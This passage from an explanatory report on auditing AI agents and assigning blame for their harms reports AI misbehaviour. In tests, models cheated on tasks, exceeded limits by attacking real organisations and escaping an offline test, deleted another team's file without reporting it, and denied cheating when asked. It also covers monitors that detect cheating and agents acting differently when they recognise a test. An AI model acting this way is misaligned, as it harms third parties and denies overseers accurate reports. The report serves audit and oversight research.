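| HUMAN Security, December 2025 | Agents, in AI-driven traffic only | 1.7% |

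If agents were 1.7% of the 4.2% that Cloudflare measured, they would have made about seven in every 10,000 requests for web pages. This estimate is rough because the two companies cover different sites and classify traffic differently. Recognisable agents were still clearly a tiny share of web traffic at the end of 2025, though agent traffic has grown since.

Cloudflare also tracks "user action" bots, which its *2025 Year in Review* defines as bots that access web content as part of a task a user has directed. Their traffic grew more than 15-fold in 2025. A chatbot that opens one page to answer a question would count, although it has much less agency than a program that books a trip. Some crawlers cannot be sorted by purpose. Weiss and colleagues report that over a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that combine search, training and agent use.

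### Agents that the counts miss

These measurements leave out agents that look like people. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) warned that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet appear in website logs as ordinary Chrome visitors, so some of TollBit's 31 "human" visits may have been agents. The opposite mistake also occurs. HUMAN Security found that many crawlers claiming to belong to ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from somebody else's computers.

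Better detection is possible. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to their own test sites and could tell them all apart from people and from one another by technical traces in the connection and the browser. Some of the agents still got past every anti-bot defence in the study.

Website owners may also lose the evidence quickly. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) studied visits to a single site using Cloudflare's total request counts, which did not record individual visits. Cloudflare kept the counts for only about a week, so the study had to save them daily. A site owner who noticed a problem after three months would have neither the totals nor records of individual visits unless somebody had set up a separate log.

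### Where documents and usage data disagree

The Index and Anthropic's study give different impressions of how closely people supervise agents. The Index describes browser agents that leave users little chance to intervene once a task begins, and business agents that run when an email arrives or a database changes, with no one present. Anthropic's study found that a person was involved in most tool calls. These findings can both be accurate because the Index records the most capable version of each product that a customer can readily set up, and gives a little-used product the same weight as a popular one. Anthropic counted actions, so a few heavily used coding tools could dominate its results.

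Claude Code appears in both the Index and the usage data, so the two sources can be compared more directly. Its Index entry lists explicit approval for editing files and running commands as a safeguard, and notes that users can switch to automatic approval. Only the usage data show that experienced users do so in more than 40% of sessions. A regulator who relied on the Index entry alone would overestimate how often anyone checks the agent's actions before they happen. The Index also shows that most other agents have no published safety results, which the usage data do not cover.

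Anthropic, which built Claude Code, documented it thoroughly and chose to release data on its use. Manus had information in only one of the eight safety fields, and no comparable usage study is available, so outsiders would have to test the agent themselves.

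## Adapting algorithm audits to agents

Outsiders who want to test an agent can borrow methods from audits of older software, but they have to change what they test, how often they test it and what access they ask for.

### Internal and external audits

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as an audit only if the auditors are separate from the team that built the system, although both may work for the same company. They call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it audits and external if it does not, so a consultancy that a company hires to test its product is an internal auditor.

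In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for auditing a product internally from its first plans to its release. Auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm, map the people making it, collect the design documents, test the system, and weigh the results before the company decides whether to release it. Internal auditors can therefore find a problem before it hurts anyone, but they may fail to persuade managers to act. Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can retaliate against internal auditors or censor their reports.

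External auditors often change one attribute and compare the results. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method in a 2004 study, sending employers in Boston and Chicago invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, they were the only plausible cause of the difference. Researchers now test software the same way, and they can publish what they like because they have no contract with the company whose software they test.

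### What New York's audit law taught

Some audits are required by law. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates that the tool is being used.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and race group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 20% of the most selected group and 15% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

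For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents because the city kept no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. In 16% of the reports, the auditors had used test data instead of records of real applicants. One audit used applicant scores from a random number function, so it could not show how the tool treated applicants.

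Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law leaves those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 20% of White applicants and 34 of 200 applicants known to be Black. The impact ratio is 0.85, which passes. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all were Black and rejected, the tool advanced only 34 of 250 Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.68. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

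The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers. Some employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set their own cut-off scores, and agents' settings would differ even more between customers.

When Gerchick and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this situation. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

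The New York State Comptroller later examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, and the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits under the law, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

### From one answer to a whole run

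Even a well-designed bias audit of this kind would cover only part of what an agent does, because it counts final selections. An agent audit has to evaluate whole trajectories. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and the mistakes are independent, the share of 50-step runs with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or an early mistake may ruin everything after it. A test of single steps therefore cannot predict how often whole runs will fail.

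A run can also go wrong partway and still end well. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a rule, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval for the new version. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot distinguish this run from one that had no problems. Because logs can be incomplete, they allow three verdicts on each rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is too incomplete to tell. Local Law 144 would have worked better with something like the third verdict, since its audits report a precise ratio even when much of the data is missing.

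Two runs of the same task can differ, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Repeating the test helps, but less than people might expect. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A company that starts 10,000 runs a day could still have close to 100 daily failures.

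An audit's result may also no longer be valid when the model, tools or websites change, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that one-time certification is insufficient for agents. An audit report should at least list the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the deployer should repeat the audit when they change. Because repeating a large audit after every small change is impractical, a sensible compromise is to run a small fixed set of tests after minor changes and a full audit when the agent gets a new model or permission.

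### Tests that affect real people

Auditors can test a risk-scoring algorithm on invented patients without harming anyone, but a test of an agent may send real emails, spend real money or take up a real recruiter's time. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

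Auditors can avoid most such damage by building a simulated environment, with its own websites, inboxes and payment system, and resetting it after each run. Resetting also lets them start two runs from exactly the same state and vary one detail. But isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

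Simulations can also mislead auditors. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that an agent may behave differently with other agents than when tested alone, and may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. Auditors should therefore compare simulated runs with logs of ordinary use. If the agent asks for approval in 40% of simulated purchases but only 10% of real ones, the simulation makes it look more closely supervised than it is.

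A simulation of a few days cannot show harm that takes months to appear. The deployer would have to keep the first audit's results and logs, and the auditor would have to return on a fixed date to check what happened to the people the agent dealt with.

### Access beyond question and answer

An auditor with "black-box" access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend more access, including an arrangement from a 2024 FAccT paper by Casper and colleagues. Under this arrangement, the company would let auditors run any test they like through an interface without handing over the model. This protects trade secrets and lets auditors test parts of a system separately.

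When auditing an agent, I would prioritize the scaffolding over the model. An auditor who can read the standing instructions, inspect and clear the memory, and switch tools off one at a time can often find the cause of a failure without seeing inside the model. But when several companies supply the parts, no single company can grant access to all of them. Deployers could write audit rights into their contracts with suppliers, and tool providers could offer test accounts.

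*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144's rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect, which leaves both to the people involved. Audits may also vary in independence, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol that grades audits of agents by how independent they are.

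### An audit of a hiring agent

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the hiring agent treats two groups equally. The company agrees to provide a copy of the agent, its instructions and its tools. The auditor first writes down the standard that equally qualified applicants should be called back at similar rates, with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. She then builds a simulated job board, inbox and calendar, and writes résumés that are alike in everything relevant to the job.

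The number of applications depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is a call-back rate of 20% in one group against 15% in the other. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if it does not. The standard formula gives the number per group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

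The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The audit needs about 1,800 applications in total. Detecting a smaller difference requires more applications, for example about 1,450 per group for 20% against 16%.

The auditor can save work by submitting each résumé twice, once under a name from each group, to separate copies of the simulation so that the agent never sees both versions. Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the difference between groups. If the agent calls back only the applicant from the first group in 8% of pairs and only the applicant from the second in 3%, about 340 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. The auditor won't know these percentages in advance, so they should run a small trial first to estimate them.

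It would be a mistake to write 45 résumés and submit each one 20 times, because the resulting 900 applications would show only how the agent treats 45 careers. Applications in the same hiring round are also not fully independent, because the candidates compete for the same places. With 50 applicants per round, 1,800 applications make only 36 rounds, and a strange decision early in one round could affect all 50 applications.

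Call-backs are only one stage of the agent's work, so the auditor needs tests for the others too:

| Stage | Test | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Run the same vacancy many times and record where the agent posts it | One group rarely hears about the job |
| Screening | Submit paired résumés under different names | Unequal call-back rates |
| Interviews | Have simulated applicants give identical answers | Harder or improper questions for one group |
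| Later rounds | Supply invented performance records and let the agent continue | A small early difference that grows |

Suppose the agent calls back 180 of 900 applicants from one group and 135 of 900 from the other. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5, and the impact ratio is 0.75. The agent fails the standard, though the true difference could be fairly small.

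The logs might then show that the agent searched the web for each applicant's name before deciding. The auditor can switch off web search and repeat the test. If the difference disappears, the search is probably the cause, and the company has something specific to fix.

To compare the agent with what it replaced, the auditor should give the same résumés to the company's recruiters or its old ranking model. But the audit would not show whether rejected applicants would have done well in the job, because the applicants are invented.

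Even if the tests are inexpensive to run, reading 1,800 trajectories at ten minutes each would take 300 hours. An auditor could have a language model read them first and then check a sample by hand. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that practitioners wanted to know how reliable such tools were, and recommends that auditors record the versions of their own agents and test those agents regularly.

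### Studies of shopping and hiring decisions

Researchers have already used several of these methods. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and let agents based on different models choose products. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The agents tended to choose products the shop endorsed and avoid those labelled as sponsored. Position on the page also affected their choices, but the most favourable positions differed between models. A seller therefore can't have the best position for every agent, and an audit of one model may not apply to another.

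In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss this harm, because it depends on how quickly the other agents reply.

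The evidence on hiring is less direct because it concerns a single decision rather than an agent's whole run. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether language models would invite candidates to interview. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Auditors who use only simple tests could therefore miss bias that appears under realistic conditions.

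None of these studies followed a commercial hiring agent from advertisement to job offer, so they cannot show how such agents treat applicants in practice.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Auditors have measured reward hacking more thoroughly. They often call it cheating, and count violations of a task's rules as well as exploited loopholes.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on cybersecurity tasks, although none was prompted to cheat. Most would not admit it when asked, so an auditor cannot rely on an agent's own account. AISI used a language model as a monitor to read whole trajectories, and compared its verdicts with cases that people had identified. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

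The security company Dreadnode found that cheating can badly distort test scores. Its study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), covers 22 models, 23 tasks and three versions of the instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% if passes that involved cheating did not count. Strict instructions that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a prompt sometimes increased cheating in four models.

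The Dreadnode researchers audited 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and instructions. That is enough to compare instructions across many models, but it shows little about how much a model varies between runs of the same task. A model also has no single rate of cheating, because the rate depends on the deployer's instructions.

In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results for 20 models. The startup tested each model on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

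| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and five repeats can easily miss occasional cheating. An agent that cheats in one run in ten has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of five runs. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

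The difference between the two Claude Opus models is a good reason to audit an agent again when its model changes. A deployer that audited its agent with Opus 5.5 and then switched to the older Opus 5, perhaps to save money, might see more than three times as much cheating. How models compare also depends on the standard used in the audit. Google's newest models did worse than the leaders on cheating but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

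Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether a scenario was fair. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. It reports results for models, so a customer's agent with other tools and instructions could do better or worse.

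All these audits depend on recognising a cheat in a long record. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Meta's researchers tested models on this task. They collected 169 trajectories, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating the researchers had inserted. A trajectory had 264 commands on average, and typically only one was the cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses cheats and when it flags legitimate commands. Only one other model scored above 53.

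*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks that software can detect when an agent takes them, so no person or model has to judge the trajectory. The method is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others. An auditor of the hiring agent could use both approaches, for instance by leaving a file of confidential medical records within the agent's reach and also reading a sample of its runs.

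### Whether audits change anything

Critics doubt that better measurement will help much. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies and related papers from 2018 to 2022, and compared them with the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 14% had the word "accountability" in their abstracts, and the academics who ran these audits rarely demanded a specific change.

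An audit can protect a company from criticism. HireVue commissioned an audit of one of its hiring tools and decided what the auditor would examine. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused the company of misrepresenting the auditor's analysis. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls the use of audits to create an impression of accountability "audit-washing". A company could do the same with an agent by publishing 300 problem-free runs of an easy task.

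Audits have had serious consequences when someone had the power to impose them. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped an algorithm's cuts to disabled people's benefits. Journalists' investigations contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. They also contributed to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants.

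These examples show that audits can work, but not how often they do, because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia, whose successes are the easiest to find. They also note that the effects of academic audits may take years to appear. Method still matters, since the audit with random scores would have been useless even to a powerful regulator.

Still, the critics are right about priorities. Birhane and colleagues found that the choice of target, a specific demand and the auditor's relationship with the people affected mattered more than technical detail. Local Law 144 required a measurement but did not require any response to a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit before they use a tool and face clear penalties if they do not. For hiring agents, a city could go further and set the consequences of each result in advance.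 For example, an agent with an impact ratio of 0.75 could lose permission to reject applicants until a new audit showed that the company had fixed the problem.

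## Experiments and surveys on assigning responsibility

A city can suspend a hiring agent that fails an audit without deciding who was to blame. But once an agent has done harm, jurors, managers and investigators have to decide. Theories differ on whether they will blame no one because so many parties were involved, or blame the nearest person. Recent experiments have begun to test these predictions, mostly by having paid online participants read short invented cases.

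### Whom people blame for a bank hack

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with 689 people in the UK and the US, all based on one story. An AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. In the misuse version, Brown orders the hack. In another, he asks only for money quickly, and the AI chooses to steal it. In a third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method. Roughly 50 to 80 people read each version and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

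| Version of the story | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87 | 57 | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
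| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. When Brown, the human in the scenario, ordered the hack, he got more blame than the AI, a large effect of 0.96 standard deviations of the difference between their ratings. When the AI chose hacking as the method, it got more blame than Brown, by 0.48 standard deviations. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference. But participants blamed humans more for the same act, giving a person who chose to hack a blame rating of 94 and an AI that did so 74.

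Adding a careless developer lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36, even though in this version he also went grocery shopping while the AI ran unsupervised. That comparison is across separate studies and only just significant (p = .044). Describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, produced a stronger result, lowering Brown's blame to 28 although he had done nothing different. A technical account of how an agent works could therefore help its user in a dispute, even if it is irrelevant to what the user did.

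Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people kept holding humans responsible. That is true of how people assign responsibility, but Matthias claimed that nobody could *fairly* be held responsible, which opinion ratings cannot settle.

Other experiments suggest that the way researchers ask about blame affects the answers. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, human or machine, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed an AI more if they thought its mind was humanlike. They then blamed the company less if they had to divide blame between the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. A headline that people "blame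 the AI instead of the company" may therefore partly reflect a requirement to divide the blame.

### The person working beside the AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the moral crumple zone. Participants read about a team of two, either a person and an AI or two people, that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member had erred. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

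In all four studies, the human got more responsibility when paired with an AI than when paired with a person:

| Participants | Who judged | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | People imagining themselves on the team | 0.24 |
| 602 | Observers | 0.71 for serious harm, 0.60 for minor harm |
| 296 | People imagining themselves on the team | 0.52 |
| 601 | Both | 0.40 for observers, 0.46 for team members |

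Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. In the third study, people assigned themselves 59 points out of 100 alongside an AI and 48 alongside a colleague. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than the colleague, and in the study that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis in advance.

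These results look like the opposite of those for the bank hack, perhaps because readers were told different things. Carro and Lagnado told readers that the AI had decided to steal, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause open, and their readers leaned towards blaming the human. If this explains the difference, people who work with an agent have a strong interest in a good log of its actions, because others may presume they are at fault when nobody can show what the agent did.

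The slider had only two ends, however, so participants could not blame the bank or the AI's supplier. The studies support Elish's claim that blame falls on the nearest human, but they do not test her argument that this protects the organisation behind the technology.

People who supervise a machine may also feel less responsible than others think they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. Depending on their group, a support system let participants choose from six, four, two or one of the listed actions, or reject them all. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in every other group. The effect was large. By a standard conversion of the test statistic, the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation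 in the ranked answers. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

Only the single-option group made better decisions, and it had the fewest crashes, but its members also felt least responsible for them. An approval button resembles the single-option condition because the user can accept or refuse the agent's plan but cannot choose another. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar drop in felt responsibility among people who worked alongside a virtual agent that could act.

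### Jurors who may not blame the AI

An American jury cannot assign fault to an AI system because the system is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reassign the AI's share of fault. In a preregistered experiment, 199 US participants each judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and data loss. They first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again.

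In the first round, 36% of the mock jurors blamed the AI. In the second, some of the AI's share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated this "leakage". The range is too wide to show how much blame deployers escape, but it does show that they don't automatically take on their system's share.

Shifting even a little blame to victims can cost them a lot of money. Suppose a juror assigns no fault to the victim of a $100,000 loss, but assigns the victim 10% when the AI can't be blamed. Where courts reduce compensation in proportion to fault, the victim receives $10,000 less. Under contributory negligence, a rule that bars compensation for any victim who is even slightly at fault, the victim receives nothing.

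Nguyen and colleagues also explained such rules to some jurors and showed them how much money was at stake. The jurors rarely moved a party's share of fault across a legal threshold, and those who did gave other reasons. Real juries may respond more. Best and Donohue, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in places where this would bar compensation. That study was observational, so other differences between the places could explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, though this would not restore compensation that victims lose because a jury blames them.

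### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also behave differently when a machine will carry out their instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls totalled 35, so reporting ten sixes earned an extra 25 cents.

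In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote an exact rule for each number, some picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and some turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The results were nearly the same:

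| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Exact rules | About 75% |
| Example reports | About 50% |
| Goal on a dial | About 15% |

When people used examples or a goal, the odds of cheating were 12.6 times higher in the first study and 20.1 times higher in the second than when they did the reporting themselves or wrote rules.

The honesty figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But random choices would have put only a sixth of the cheats at the most dishonest setting, whereas the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* puts the share who cheated to the fullest extent at between a third and a half. The main findings also held when Köbis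 and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories.

The vagueness of an instruction seems to affect cheating more than whether a machine or a human receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked machines for no more of it than humans. In a similar game about taxes, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small difference.

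Machines obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did. In the die game, GPT-4 complied with instructions to cheat fully 93% of the time, compared with 42% for people, even though the people earned a bonus for complying. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. The models tested are now old, so the rates may not apply to current agents, and the stakes were a few cents.

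The finding about vague goals is more likely to last, because it concerns people. It is also troubling alongside the bank hack, where the user who asked only for money got 50 points of blame and the one who ordered the theft got 87. Someone who gives an agent a profitable goal and leaves the method open may be more tempted to cheat and less likely to be blamed. Underspecification, one of the four characteristics of agency in Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper, makes it easy to delegate in this way.

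### A risk map written by a language model

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to map the risks of agents across ordinary jobs. Their 8,356 risk scenarios came from a language model, gpt-4o-mini, rather than from workers. The researchers gave the model 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and a framework for thinking about agents, which they had refined after interviewing three experts.

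Forty-five workers in ten occupations then rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own jobs, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated the whole set higher, at 4.81. The researchers added 233 documented incidents and failures to the scenarios and sorted them all into 15 categories. Another 26 workers tested the categories and generally found them easier to use than two existing schemes.

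Mistaken actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3%. A model wrote the scenarios, so these shares don't measure how often either problem occurs. The model was also instructed to consider how people and agents interact, which probably helps explain why so many of the risks involved those interactions. The most useful result is the hypothesis that keeping a person involved may gradually make that person worse at noticing errors. A study that followed workers over several months could test it.

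### Finding the agent and the step at fault

If people assume the human is at fault when the facts are missing, software that reconstructs the facts could make blame fairer. The Who&When benchmark, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a program can read the log of a failed run by several agents and name the agent and the step that caused the failure. The best of the original methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

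Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, reran the benchmark's 184 logs with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. At best, the model identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of cases, when it read the log step by step, and the responsible step in 33.7%, when it repeatedly halved the part of the log it was searching. Stronger models would probably do better, but at these rates a company that disciplined the supplier the model named would be wrong about half the time.

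The benchmark also labels exactly one culprit per log. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others said nothing during the decisive error but was not labelled the culprit. Their system, Audita, can assign responsibility to several agents, to an agent that failed to act, or to no agent.

### Why the last agent need not be the cause

Suppose an online shop uses three agents. The cost agent reads suppliers' invoices, the pricing agent adds 25% to each cost, and the promotions agent runs discounts of up to 20%. A supplier invoices the shop €40 for a kettle that normally sells for €50, but the cost agent records €4. The pricing agent sets the price to €5. Ten minutes later the promotions agent tries to cut the price to €3, but the website rejects the change because the sales calendar is locked. Customers then buy 200 kettles at €5, and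 the shop loses €7,000.

Audita would first check whether each message took effect and contributed to the outcome. The promotions agent's order for an absurd price did not, so Audita would conclude that the agent did not cause the loss, even though the order is the last entry before the sales and makes the agent look responsible.

For the remaining messages, Audita looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm, sometimes while holding other messages as they were. An agent's degree of responsibility is:

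degree = 1 ÷ (number of messages changed + number held fixed)

Changing the cost agent's message alone would have prevented the loss, so its degree is 1. The pricing agent's degree is also 1, because without its message the price would have stayed at €50. Degrees don't have to add up to 1, unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. If two agents had each sent an order that was enough on its own to cause the loss, preventing it would have required changing both orders, and each agent's degree would be ½.

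Audita then checks whether each agent broke a duty that somebody had registered for it:

| Agent | Degree | Broke a duty? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | Yes: the figure did not match the invoice | Culpable |
| Pricing | 1 | No: it added 25% as required | Involved, not culpable |
| Promotions | 0 | Yes: the cut exceeded 20% | At fault, but did not cause the loss |

Audita works from signed messages in a tamper-evident log. Before it reports a message as a cause, it reruns the events with that message changed to confirm that the risk of harm falls.

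Du and Chen prove that an agent that kept to its registered duties can never be found culpable, even if other agents conspire to make its conduct a real cause of harm. In 600 simulated conspiracies, the victim's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. They also prove that deleting evidence cannot clear a guilty agent unnoticed, because Audita then reports a range of possible degrees and flags what is missing. Another theorem shows that no auditor that relies only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. For example, if the invoice itself had wrongly listed €4, the cost agent would have copied it faithfully and broken no duty.

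Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Most commercial agents don't meet the first assumption because they run on models that another company hosts. For these agents, Audita can provide only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

In tests on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning degrees of responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Audita made no errors on a set of simulated accidents. But Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so these results show that it applies that theory accurately, and a court may prefer another theory. In a more telling test of 300 accidents with no culprit,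 Audita blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone, even though the instructions let them answer "none".

The verdict also depends on the duties. If the shop had required the pricing agent to query any price change above 50%, that agent would be culpable too. When Du and Chen changed the duties and kept the facts the same, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has great influence over who gets the blame. Finding the cost agent culpable does not settle whether its developer, its deployer or the shop must pay.

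### From experiments to courts and companies

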